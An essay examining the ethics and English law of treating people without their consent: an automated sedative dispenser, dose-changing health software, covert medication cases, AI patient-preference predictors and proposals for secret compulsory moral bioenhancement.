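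Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the proposal may influence products. They describe flourishing as a mixture of health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and accept that the mixture differs between cultures and individuals. They would let users and communities decide which goals a system pursues. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help her act on her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals.

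By this standard, version 4 of the dispenser is an imposition no matter how well the woman sleeps. The standard is harder to apply when "users and communities" disagree. A care home's residents might vote for a system that discourages drinking, while one resident who enjoys an evening whisky votes against it. The community would then have authorised the goal without her agreement.

### False alarms: a worked example

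Suppose 100,000 people take a blood-thinning drug and 100 of them are at serious risk of a dangerous bleed. A health service runs software that searches their records and lowers the dose of anyone it flags, without asking them. The software flags 90 percent of the people at serious risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95 percent of the others (its specificity). These numbers are illustrative.

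The software flags 90 of the 100 people at serious risk. It also flags 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. It therefore lowers the dose for 5,085 people, fewer than 2 percent of whom are at serious risk, even though a detector with these figures seems accurate. Scanning for suicide risk, or for anything else rare, has the same problem.

Let B be the benefit of each correct intervention, H the harm of each mistaken one, and A the cost of overriding anyone, whether or not the software was right about them. Then:

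Net value = 90B − 4,995H − 5,085A

If overriding people does no harm in itself, A is zero, and the policy does more good than harm only if B is greater than 55.5H. If A is above zero, B must be greater than 55.5H + 56.5A.

A lower dose of a blood thinner makes a stroke more likely. Suppose a stroke is exactly as bad as a bleed, every correct change of dose prevents one bleed, and A is zero. If the lower dose causes a stroke in one in 100 of the wrongly flagged patients, the policy prevents 90 bleeds and causes about 50 strokes. If it causes a stroke in one in 50, the policy causes about 100 strokes, so the health service should have done nothing.

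If the detector had a specificity of 99.9 percent, it would wrongly flag only about 100 people, and B would need to be only 1.1 times H. The false-alarm objection is therefore much weaker against an excellent detector than against a mediocre one.

The health service could also keep the original software and use it to decide whom to contact. Suppose everyone it flagged accepted a second test that was equally accurate and independent of the first. About 81 people at serious risk and 250 others would test positive again, so B would need to be only about three times H. The second test would miss nine more people at risk. But the service would have overridden nobody, and patients could mention things missing from their records.

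People could also say how they weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding. A woman whose mother lost her speech after a stroke might accept a much higher risk of bleeding to avoid having a stroke herself. Using the same values of B and H for all 100,000 people would misrepresent her priorities, even if those values were correct on average.

### Is consent a cost or a constraint?

Conly thinks the costs and benefits alone determine whether paternalism is acceptable, and she counts people's feelings about being controlled among the costs. An economist might measure such a cost by what people would pay to avoid it, such as the dollar they would pay to avoid a warning label.

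If A measures only feelings, however, a secret intervention counts as less harmful than an open one, because people cannot resent what they never discover. The operator in version 4 would then have a reason to hide the sedative more carefully. Someone who favours the cost view can avoid this by counting the loss of control as bad for the woman even if she never notices it. This fits Dworkin's reading of Mill, on which liberty is part of a good life as well as a means to one. The hidden dose then counts as a harm, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh it.

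One objection to acting without consent for the sake of better outcomes is that consent limits what others may do to a person in pursuit of good results, so it should not be weighed against those results. Dworkin distinguishes between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who only promotes patients' control over their own treatment would override one patient to stop a colleague from overriding two others, while someone who honours that control would refuse. Dworkin notes that we give competent patients an absolute right to decide about their treatment, although we know that some will damage their health and that interference could sometimes even advance their autonomy. He doubts that judging acts only by their consequences can justify such a right.

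They could answer that the right has good consequences overall, because doctors make mistakes and patients who feared being overridden might stay away from hospitals. This is a reasonable defence of the right against human doctors, but it makes the right depend on doctors' errors and patients' fears. The defence would fail if a machine hardly ever made mistakes and nobody noticed what it did. Anyone who thinks such a machine would still wrong the woman by drugging her is treating her consent as a constraint.

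An absolute constraint would forbid even the one-minute delay to the woman's drink that could save her life. Threshold views are meant to avoid this result. On these views, the consent requirement rules out interference for ordinary benefits but gives way when the stakes are high enough. They could permit the delay but not the nightly sedative. A small surplus of benefit over harm would not be enough. In the blood-thinner example, a threshold view could still forbid the policy even if B were 60 times H.

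Much depends on whether small benefits to many people can add up to reach the threshold for acting without consent. If they can, a machine that manages millions of people could be justified in overriding all of them to spare each a mild headache. If the stakes must be high enough for each person, the health service may not meet the threshold. A dangerous bleed is grave, but a flagged patient has less than a 2 percent chance of being at serious risk of one. Benefits to third parties would need a separate justification.

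Conly objects that nobody can say how great or immediate a harm must be to meet the threshold. Many people accept seat-belt laws because a crash does great and immediate harm. She asks why a slow-developing cancer should count for less, and whether only death is bad enough or brain damage and paralysis also qualify. Since she finds no principled line, she weighs costs and benefits instead.

A threshold can be vague and still settle clear cases. Parents may not know the exact temperature at which a child should see a doctor, but they know that 37 degrees is too low and 41 is more than enough. Conly's point about slow harms is harder to answer, because a death in thirty years is still a death. But a slow harm usually leaves time to warn the person, hear her reasons and let her change her mind, so there is less need to override her. If software predicts that a patient will bleed within a month,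 the health service normally has time to phone her before it changes her dose.

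## Incapacity, emergencies and other substitutes for consent

The health service cannot ask an unconscious patient for consent, and asking may achieve little if the patient has advanced dementia. Somebody then has to decide without it. Law and medical ethics recognise several substitutes for consent, and the operator of an automated system might appeal to any of them.

### Emergencies

When an unconscious patient is bleeding heavily, doctors treat her without waiting for her agreement. They presume she would want urgent treatment, since most people would and there is no time to ask. Evidence about the particular patient can defeat this presumption. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal considered the case of a Jehovah's Witness who arrived at hospital unconscious after a car crash, with a card in her purse refusing blood. Her doctor knew about the card but gave her a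 transfusion, which may well have saved her life. The court held that he had committed battery and upheld an award of 20,000 Canadian dollars.

Some machines already treat people under this presumption. A fully automatic public defibrillator checks the heart rhythm of a person who has collapsed and delivers a shock without anyone pressing a button. The patient has not consented, but the machine's role is limited. A bystander must first find her unresponsive and attach the pads, the device delivers a shock only for rhythms that a shock can correct, and paramedics soon take over.

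Burton and colleagues describe Joe, a fictional heart patient with an implanted defibrillator and a do-not-resuscitate order from some years ago. They ask whether the device itself, a control system or a human monitor should be able to decide not to restart his heart. The defibrillator follows its settings whatever his medical records contain, so the order protects him only if someone changes the settings.

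The presumption doesn't cover the dispenser, because the woman's bad nights are not an emergency. They recur, so the operator can ask her or consult people who know her on the days in between.

### Research without consent

In the United States, an FDA regulation (21 CFR 50.24) lets researchers test emergency treatments on people who have not consented. An ethics review board has to find, among other things, that:

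- the patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- their condition prevents them from consenting, treatment must start before researchers could get a representative's consent, and nobody could have identified the patients beforehand;
- taking part could benefit them directly;
- the researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise.

The researchers must also consult the communities where the study will take place and announce it publicly. For each patient, they must try to reach a legal representative in the time available or, failing that, a relative who can object. As soon as feasible, they must tell the patient or her family about the study and explain that she can leave it.

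From 2003 to 2006, in a trial conducted under this rule, US ambulance crews gave badly injured patients the blood substitute PolyHeme because ambulances seldom carried blood. Patients could then stay on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours in hospital, where blood was available. In an open letter to review boards (2006), the bioethicists Kipnis, King and Nelson objected that the hospital phase did not meet the rule's condition that available treatments be unsatisfactory. The same mistake could easily happen with an automated device, which keeps running after an emergency unless someone has programmed it to stop.

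Another US regulation, 45 CFR 46.116, allows a review board to waive consent for research that carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. The research must be impracticable without the waiver, the waiver must not adversely affect participants' rights or welfare, and researchers should inform participants afterwards where appropriate. This is the closest substitute to permission for managing a group, because the board approves a whole study without considering each participant. But the board can approve only research, and only under a written plan with a stated purpose. A test of whether a pill reminder works better at eight or nine in the evening might qualify. An experiment with sedative doses would carry too much risk, and would also fail the emergency rule, because poor sleep does not put the woman's life in immediate danger.

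### Best interests in English law

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs most decisions for adults who lack capacity. Carers must assume that a person has capacity unless it is shown that she does not, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide. An unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks capacity. If she cannot make a particular decision when it is needed, whoever acts for her must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

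The decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when. The decision-maker must also encourage the person to take part in the decision as far as they can, and take account of their past and present wishes, beliefs and values. Where practicable, the decision-maker must consult the person's carers and anyone the person has named.

According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the Act does not define "best interests" because it covers so many kinds of decisions and circumstances. But a closed-loop dispenser needs a defined target, such as fewer movements per night. If the woman worked night shifts for thirty years, a carer who knows this might make her toast at three in the morning instead of sedating her, while the mattress sensor would record only that she was out of bed.

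The Act protects a carer from liability if she has taken reasonable steps to establish whether the person has capacity and if, "when doing the act", she reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests. A nurse who gives a sedative by hand can hold these beliefs as she does so. When a dispenser releases it at two in the morning, there may be no carer awake to hold them. A court might treat the nurse's programming of the device as the relevant act, but her beliefs would then have to cover every dose the settings allow, including doses on nights when the woman is lucid.

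The manufacturer's duties are also unclear. In a report for the Council of Europe, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Mittelstadt (2021) notes that clinicians' professional standards may or may not bind the developers of medical AI.

The Act sets stricter conditions for restraint, which includes restricting a person's freedom of movement even if she does not resist. A sedative that keeps the woman in bed could count as restraint. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the woman herself, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Reducing night-time call-outs would not meet this condition. Preventing falls might, but the operator would have to know how likely this woman is to fall.

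The Court of Appeal held in *Townsend v Epsom & Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026) that every decision about the care and treatment of an adult without capacity must be in the adult's best interests, with no exception for clinical decisions. The case concerned a hospital's decision to stop offering a man dialysis. An operator might argue that nightly doses are clinical or technical details that need no best-interests decision of their own, but the court rejected a similar argument.

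Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* criticises the ruling, which is hard to reconcile with an earlier Supreme Court decision that people without capacity cannot demand more than people who have it. The Supreme Court will now review *Townsend*, according to Medical Futility Blog's *UK Medical Futility / NBT / PIT Disputes* (2026). The dispute is about treatment that doctors no longer want to give, so the outcome is unlikely to make it easier to give people treatment they are refusing.

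### A proxy's decision

A person who still has capacity can sign a lasting power of attorney, which appoints someone to make decisions for her if she loses it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney for health and welfare must be an individual aged 18 or over. A trust corporation can be an attorney only for property and money. The woman therefore could not appoint the dispenser, or the company that runs it, even if she trusted its decisions more than her son's.

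She could appoint her son, and he could agree to the dispenser on her behalf. His authority would begin only when she could not make the decision herself, or he reasonably believed she could not. He would have to act in her best interests and follow any restrictions she had written into the document. He could agree to a limited range of doses, much as she did in version 1. But if he agreed to whatever doses the software might choose in the coming years, it is hard to see how he could have considered whether each one was in her interests. He would need to see the readings and be able to stop the machine.

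### Hiding medicine with a court's approval

English judges have sometimes approved covert medicine, though the Court of Protection, a court for people who lack capacity, treats it as a serious interference with private life. The argument for covert medicine was strong in the court's 2020 case *An NHS Trust v XB & Ors*. XB, a man in his fifties with schizophrenia, was in a high-security hospital and had dangerously high blood pressure. He understood what high blood pressure could do, but thought staff were lying when they told him he had it. A cardiologist estimated that without treatment he had an 80 percent risk of dying within two years.

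Staff began hiding a drug in XB's coffee in autumn 2019, and he found out that November. In March 2020 he signed an agreement to take tablets openly, but he withdrew twelve days later. Staff began hiding a different drug in April, and his blood pressure fell. Mrs Justice Theis declared this covert treatment lawful. Leaving him untreated or continuing to offer him tablets he refused would probably have led to serious illness or early death. Using force could have injured him and strained his heart.

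Doctors had assessed XB's capacity five times in under two years. The clinical team reviewed the covert treatment every week and planned to tell him about it soon. The judge still criticised the hospital for going to court so late. XB's siblings had been asking for an independent decision since 2019, and staff had not invited them to the meeting that first approved giving him the drug covertly.

Ending covert treatment can be harder than starting it. The Court of Appeal's *A (Covert Medication: Residence)* (2024) concerned a 25-year-old woman with a mild learning disability, autism and a condition that had prevented puberty. She lived in a care home against her wishes. From December 2020, staff offered her hormone tablets every day and, when she refused, crushed them into her food. She went through puberty without learning why. For almost two years, the court kept the treatment secret even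 from her mother.

In 2022 the trial judge, Mr Justice Poole, ordered a plan for moving to open treatment. Nobody drew one up, because the professionals did not think stopping was in her best interests. In 2024 he decided that the treatment should end, and that she should learn about it in a controlled way and go home. Continuing the drug would have protected her bones and heart, but its main benefit, puberty, was now irreversible, and the secrecy required her to stay in the care home. He remarked that people should ask how and when covert medication will end before they begin it. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

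One of the judge's reasons was that the patient would probably find out sooner or later, since "all it takes is for one person to make one mistake on one day". A dispenser that reliably crushed every tablet would weaken this reason but not his others, and she could still find out from a leaflet or a careless visitor. Making discovery less likely could also let covert treatment continue for years after it had achieved its main benefit, because nothing would force anyone to reconsider it.

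The closest precedent for version 3 is *AG v BMBC* (2016), in which a care home covertly gave sedatives to a 92-year-old woman. According to the judge's account in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty*, nobody had properly reviewed the decision, her family and social worker seem to have had no part in it, and the home apparently did not tell the supervising authority when it changed the drug. District Judge Bellamy recommended regular reviews, and an additional one after any change to covert medication or the treatment regime. His ruling does not bind other courts, but it is a sensible guide for an operator.

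If the review requirement is read literally, a dispenser that chooses a new dose every night would trigger a review every morning. Its operator could argue that the approved regime is a range of doses, so a new dose within that range doesn't change the regime. As with the woman's own consent in version 1, this argument is stronger if the range is narrow. Judges do approve some unscheduled sedation. Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Court approves sedative PRN medication* (2026) describes a 37-minute hearing at which everyone agreed that carers could give a person a sedative as needed. The judge still checked that the restrictions were justified and had safeguards. But "as needed" normally means that a carer looks at the person and judges that she needs the drug, and a closed-loop dispenser removes that step.

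In *Re AB* (2016), the court approved actively lying to a woman about her medicine, though Ruck Keene's *Court of Protection approves administration of medication by deception* notes that the case was too specific to offer much general guidance. The judge, quoted on the legal blog Suesspicious Minds, distinguished lying to her from concealing the truth but doubted that there was much moral difference. If a woman asks a talking dispenser what is in her drink and it answers "just blackcurrant", permission to hide the drug would not obviously cover the lie.

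### Advance directives

A person can also make decisions about her treatment before she loses capacity. In England, an adult can make an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment, and if it is valid and applies to the situation, carers must follow it as if she were refusing now. It does not apply if circumstances she did not anticipate would have affected her decision. She can use an advance decision only to refuse a treatment such as sedatives, not to demand it, so a note that she would be happy for software to manage her medicines counts only as evidence of her wishes.

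A person's earlier decision can conflict with what they seem to want later. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had refused treatment for any other serious illness she might develop once she had Alzheimer's. He thought her earlier decision should prevail because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo may no longer care about her earlier concerns, and that doctors should protect the person who is enjoying her life now.

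Programming the software to use only the earlier document in effect applies Ronald Dworkin's view, while relying only on tonight's sensor readings is closer to Dresser's. English law requires the decision-maker to consider both past and present wishes unless there is a binding refusal. The dispenser's operator would therefore need someone who can compare what the woman once wrote with how she behaves now.

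### Ulysses contracts

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In a Ulysses contract, a person similarly asks others to override a refusal she expects to make later. People with bipolar disorder sometimes want to arrange treatment this way for a future manic episode. In a UK survey by Gergel and colleagues (2021), 82 percent of the 565 people with the disorder who commented on the idea endorsed it and 12 percent rejected it. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell.

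People who have had episodes before know what one is like and can describe its early signs, so they are not agreeing to the unknown. Suppose the woman with the dispenser sometimes panics after midnight, refuses her sedative because she thinks it is poison, and regrets it the next day. At lunchtime, she could ask her carers to give her the sedative anyway when this happens. This request would be much better evidence of her wishes than a relative's guess.

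Under a Ulysses contract, somebody must still decide whether a patient's refusal is the one she foresaw when she agreed to be overridden. She may refuse a sedating drink because she believes it is poison, or because she has a funeral at nine and does not want to feel drowsy. Ulysses' crew could see when they had passed the island, but a dispenser that detects only a raised heart rate and the word "no" would treat the two refusals alike. A Ulysses contract for a machine would therefore need narrow conditions, an expiry date, and a person who checks before the machine acts. In England, it could not normally override a refusal she has the capacity to make, so it would mainly guide carers when she lacks capacity.

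### Hypothetical consent

If the woman never made any arrangement, an operator may say that she would have agreed if asked under suitable conditions. Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to this kind of argument in *The Original Position* (1973), where he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns it is worth far more. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

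Dworkin thought that a hypothetical agreement could at best draw attention to some other argument, such as that an arrangement is fair. By the same reasoning, if the operator says that the woman would have agreed because sleep is good for her, the imagined agreement adds nothing to the argument from better outcomes.

David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide, and it requires actual consent. Non-alienation is living in line with one's own deep commitments. What a person would have agreed to can matter for non-alienation, even if nobody asked her.

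An unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carries no card refusing blood illustrates the difference. She cannot exercise sovereignty, but if her husband tells the surgeon that she would refuse blood, a transfusion would put her life at odds with her faith. Her hypothetical refusal therefore gives the surgeon a reason to withhold blood, though she has given no instruction. This seems right, but it answers Dworkin only in part. Enoch can explain why the woman's own values should guide her carers once she cannot decide, but not how an operator could use those values to override her decisions while she can still make them.

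### Predicting what a patient would choose

Carers using substituted judgement try to choose as the patient would have chosen, but they are often wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled 16 studies in which patients answered questions about imagined illnesses and their surrogates, mostly close relatives, predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them beforehand.

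Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from the preferences of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex. One objection is that the preferences of most 82-year-old women are a poor basis for deciding how to treat one of them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) try to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They propose adapting a large language model to one person, using material such as the person's emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment choices. If that person became incapacitated, doctors or relatives could use the model to predict what the patient would choose.

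Earp and colleagues argued that such a system was technically feasible, but they had not tested one on patients. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (Ars Technica, 2025) reported that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate, although a researcher at the University of Washington was taking the first steps towards a pilot in Seattle. Relatives' 68 percent accuracy leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it does not show that a predictor would do better. A fair test would ask people who have capacity about specific treatments, then compare how accurately the predictor and their relatives guessed their answers. Even that would measure only what healthy people say about imagined illnesses, and nobody can ask a patient who never regains capacity whether the prediction was right.

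The training data could also mislead. Most people write far more about work and holidays than about whether they would accept a ventilator, and they present themselves differently to an employer than to a sister. A fluent answer in the patient's own style might persuade a tired family more than the evidence warrants. The system would be safer if it displayed the uncertainty of its answer and the passages supporting it, rather than imitating the patient.

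A more basic objection is that even a correct prediction is not authorisation. In Enoch's terms, a prediction can help carers avoid alienating her from her values, but acting on it is not an exercise of her sovereignty.

Defenders of the predictor can reply that a relative's guess is not authorisation either. When a patient is unconscious, carers have to use some estimate of her wishes, and it would be odd to prefer a worse estimate because a human made it. This is a good reply if the predictor proves more accurate and only informs the decision, but it is a weaker argument for replacing the relative. The patient may have appointed her daughter to decide for her, which is authorisation, and doctors can ask the daughter for her reasons. The daughter may also know that her mother changed her mind too recently for the change to appear in the predictor's training data.

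A patient could consent in advance to her relatives consulting a predictor, but she would still not have consented to whatever treatment it recommended.

### Versions 3 and 4 of the dispenser

Suppose that in version 3 the woman has dementia and cannot decide about the sedative at any hour. Her carers would first have to try less restrictive measures, such as a later bedtime, and offer her the drug openly. If a best-interests meeting then approved hiding it, the meeting could authorise half a milligram a night for one month and set a date for deciding whether to stop. The dispenser could give less on nights when she was already drowsy, within limits set by a doctor because stopping some sedatives suddenly is risky. It should not raise the dose by itself, because an increase calls for a review. The dispenser would still be useful, as it might detect drowsiness sooner than a night nurse with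 thirty other residents.

Her capacity may instead come and go. If she can decide at noon but not at midnight, someone should ask her at noon, because the decision can wait until then. If she agrees, her carers have her consent and no reason to hide anything. If she understands the question and refuses night-time sedatives, her refusal can be legally binding in advance even if it is only spoken, since English law requires writing only for refusals of life-sustaining treatment. Version 4 would then apply, although the software might still list her as lacking capacity.

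In version 4 she has capacity and has refused. Her son's power of attorney gives him no authority over the decision, and she has made no Ulysses contract. Even if a predictor trained on forty years of her letters gave a 95 percent chance that she would accept, her refusal would still settle the matter, and the useful response would be to ask her why she refused.

English law allows some treatment even when a patient with capacity refuses it. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent, although some treatments require a second doctor's approval and a tribunal can review her detention. This power does not extend to a woman who lives at home and would rather sleep badly than feel foggy in the morning.

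## Treating a whole population in secret to prevent catastrophe

The woman in version 4 of the dispenser harms nobody by lying awake, so an operator who drugs her can justify it only as being for her own good. Some philosophers defend treatment without consent as a way to protect other people. They discuss moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to improve people's moral motivation or conduct, for example by making them more empathetic. They argue that it should be compulsory for everyone if it could prevent a global catastrophe. The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield adds that people should not know they are receiving it.

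### From fluoride to compulsory enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed compulsory moral enhancement in 2008. Harris (2011), a critic, lists the steps of their argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. Doing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups, and perhaps single individuals, harm millions with nuclear or biological weapons. Even if only a tiny fraction of people would want to do this, a population of billions is bound to include some. The result could be "ultimate harm", in which humanity dies out or life becomes too miserable to be worth living. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) add that traditional moral education is probably too weak to prevent this.

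Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that safe moral enhancements should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are the least likely to take them. They defended the claim again in *Should moral bioenhancement be compulsory?* (2014). Gibson writes in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) that their more recent work has moved away from it.

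The argument for secret treatment can appeal to Mill's harm principle, since the aim is to prevent harm to others. But almost none of the people given the drug would have attacked anybody. Quarantine also confines people who turn out to be healthy, but usually only for days or weeks, and they know why.

The comparison with fluoride supports compulsion better than it supports secrecy. Towns normally announce that they fluoridate their water, and residents can campaign against it or buy bottled water. Fluoride also acts on teeth rather than motives. Education shapes motives, but a pupil can argue with her teacher. The comparison also extends easily to drugs that improve thinking. Bioethics Today reports that Savulescu raised the possibility of adding these to water, like fluoride, or to cereals, like folate.

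### Crutchfield's case for secrecy

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), Crutchfield assumes that moral bioenhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm, and compares two ways of making it compulsory. In an open programme, children receive it from a doctor, as they do vaccines, and it goes on their health records. In a secret programme, they receive it at their vaccination appointments, but it does not go on their records, and only a few people know about it, not including the children or their parents. A secret programme could also deliver it through the water supply or the ventilation of public buildings.

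Because ultimate harm threatens whole populations, Crutchfield treats preventing it as a matter of public health. Ethicists in that field weigh an intervention's benefits to the population against values such as individual liberty. He argues that secrecy does better on five of these values:

- *Utility.* People cannot dodge a drug they have never heard of, so fewer would remain unenhanced and able to cause a catastrophe. Those who would have objected also avoid the distress of knowing.
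- *Liberty.* An open programme needs fines, isolation or prison for people who refuse, and a secret one does not. Ultimate harm would also destroy liberty, since the dead have none.
- *Equality.* Rich people could afford the fines in an open programme, and doctors who disapproved might skip the dose. A secret programme treats everyone alike.
- *Fairness.* Nobody can leave the burden to others.
- *Autonomy.* People find it easier to embrace their new values as their own if they don't know that a drug produced them.

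Crutchfield concedes that an open programme is more transparent and may better promote solidarity, since people could join together to protest against it. It may also better preserve trust, which the discovery of a secret programme would damage. He does not rank the values, but points out that utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central to moral and political philosophy. He says anyone who prefers openness must show that transparency, trust and solidarity matter more. But how often philosophers discuss a value is a poor measure of its weight in a particular case. Transparency matters far more when a few people can alter everyone's motives than when a council chooses a colour for its buses.

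The claim about liberty takes account of the penalties for refusing but not the option to refuse. In his 2023 criticism of Crutchfield's argument, Louis Austin-Eames points out that an obstacle remains even if a person is unaware of it. A woman who would rather pay a fine than take the drug can keep her character unchanged under an open programme, whereas a secret one changes it without giving her the choice.

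The claim about equality compares recipients only with each other. Crutchfield replies that any compulsory programme, open or secret, puts administrators above recipients. But voters can remove administrators they know about, so the inequality is much greater when the programme is secret.

### How much protection would secrecy add?

Austin-Eames grants that more people would avoid an open programme than a secret one and that this would raise the risk of catastrophe, but he asks by how much. He imagines a government disguising Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines to reach the roughly 3 percent of people in the UK who refused Covid-19 vaccines in the summer of 2021. He thinks the small gain would not have justified the deception.

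As an invented example, suppose that 800 people in the world would cause a catastrophe if they could, and that each has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. Without enhancement, the risk of catastrophe is about 7.7 percent. Now suppose the drug works perfectly and 3 percent of the population avoid an open programme. If would-be attackers avoid it at the same rate as everyone else, 24 of them remain and the risk is about 0.24 percent. A secret programme that reached everybody would remove only that remaining risk. But if half of the would-be attackers avoid the open programme, 400 remain, and a secret programme would remove a risk of about 3.9 percent.

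Persson and Savulescu claim that the worst people are the least willing to take the drug, which makes the second figure more relevant. But Crutchfield accepts that a secret programme would not reach everyone either, since some people avoid public water, vaccines and public buildings. He thinks these people seldom have access to dangerous technology, but a terrorist with a private well and an internet connection would be an exception.

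Crutchfield also calls the cost of ultimate harm "indefinitely high", so that no sacrifice to prevent it could be too great. If this were right, he would not need to compare values, because the slightest reduction in risk would justify secrecy, and also a camera in every bedroom. But a 0.1 percent chance of ultimate harm seems to him too small to justify starting the programme, so he evidently accepts some limit on what may be sacrificed to prevent it.

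### Is it a public health measure?

Alexander Zambrano made two objections to Crutchfield's 2019 article, and Crutchfield replied to both in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2020). The first objection is that preventing ultimate harm does not meet Zambrano's three conditions for public health officials to restrict liberty. The harm must be specific and identifiable, officials must be able to identify how it would occur, and there must be direct evidence that it is imminent or would be without the intervention. A whooping cough vaccine meets all three. Ultimate harm, however, could come from a virus, a war or a changing climate, and nobody can specify how or when it would occur.

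Crutchfield replies that these conditions would rule out many accepted measures. Tobacco taxes restrict people's choices to prevent cancers that may appear decades later, if at all. Officials may have to recall spinach from a whole region before they know which farm is making people ill, or quarantine a patient with a new disease before they know how it spreads.

This is a good reply to conditions that every measure must meet, but it does not make secret enhancement comparable to the examples. A smoker can pay the tax, and shoppers can eat cabbage for a week. Quarantine is harsher, but it is temporary, and officials can end it when they learn more. A lasting, secret change to everyone's motives should need better evidence than any of these measures, but the evidence for it is weaker.

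*Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* (2025) uses moral bioenhancement to test definitions of public health. It describes adding compounds similar to oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behaviour, to the water supply to reduce violence and discrimination. Such a programme would benefit everyone by medical means, but the article argues that there are compelling reasons not to class it as public health. If so, Crutchfield cannot rely on public health's tolerance for restricting liberty merely because his method is medical and the danger is widespread.

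### Can a secret drug respect autonomy?

Crutchfield holds that autonomy requires a person's thinking to be independent of outside manipulation and her values to be authentic. He thinks secrecy makes no difference to independence, because the drug works the same way whether or not she knows about it. But he thinks secrecy better protects authenticity, because a woman who knows that a drug made her kinder may feel that the kindness isn't really hers.

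Zambrano's second objection is that secret treatment harms autonomy more than open treatment does. People who know about the drug can try to resist its effects and decide whether to accept their new values. He also imagines an evil genius who secretly gives people immoral desires that feel like their own. Crutchfield's view implies that these desires are authentic, which Zambrano finds implausible.

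Crutchfield accepts the implication. He argues that all our mental states have causes outside us, so if outside causes made a desire inauthentic, no desire would be authentic. He thinks the secret drug threatens a person's authenticity no more than a watermelon display at the front of a shop that makes a customer want one. On whether people could resist the drug's effects, he replies that a drug they could resist would not work. He says a fair comparison is between two effective programmes, and people could not simply reject their new values in either. He adds that knowing about an influence often gives little protection from it. For example, two identical grey squares look different against different backgrounds even to someone who knows about the illusion.

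The reply about resistance is persuasive. Austin-Eames also doubts that people could discard a deeply held value on learning where it came from, any more than they could their eye colour. The reply about watermelons is much weaker, because a shopper can see the display and walk past it. And if values count as authentic whenever they feel like one's own, then more skilful deception makes people more authentic, which makes this standard a poor way to judge concealment.

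Austin-Eames proposes a simpler reason to prefer openness, which is that people can refuse only what they know about. This freedom may not mean much if refusing leads to prison. But those who refuse can also go to court or campaign for repeal, and the public can end an open programme that turns out badly.

### Publicity and the risk of discovery

Under the publicity requirement, a policy is acceptable only if the people responsible could defend it openly to those it affects. Immanuel Kant proposed a version of it in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Henry Sidgwick disagreed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), allowing that it may sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly.

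The requirement permits some secrets. A tax office does not have to announce whom it will audit, because it can openly defend a policy of surprise audits. A parliament could similarly debate and pass a law allowing secret enhancement at an unannounced time. But everyone would then know that they might already have received the drug. Crutchfield argued in an earlier article that enhancement fails if people know that something is manipulating their moral capacities. Suspicion might also make it fail. In that case, only a programme that the public never suspected could work, and no official could defend it openly without ending it.

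Crutchfield's conditions for restricting liberty include public justification and using the least restrictive means. When he compares the programmes, he checks for transparency instead of public justification and finds that the secret programme fails. He thinks the open one also fails, because it is not the least restrictive. If both conditions are necessary, his argument permits neither programme. He could drop the transparency condition, and he argues in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021) that transparency is unnecessary. He cites research suggesting that many people are content for officials to make policy out of sight as long as they can look into it when they want to. But he acknowledges that nobody could look into this programme, so the research gives little support for keeping it secret.

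Other defenders of coercion try to justify it to the people coerced. Sirgiovanni and Garasic (2020), in *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths*, explain that Baccarini and Malatesti defend coercive enhancement of psychopaths using Gerald Gaus's idea of open justification. Under this idea, the reasons for a demand must take account of the beliefs and preferences of the person it is addressed to. The administrators of a secret programme for everybody would have to guess at such reasons for billions of people, none of whom could correct them.

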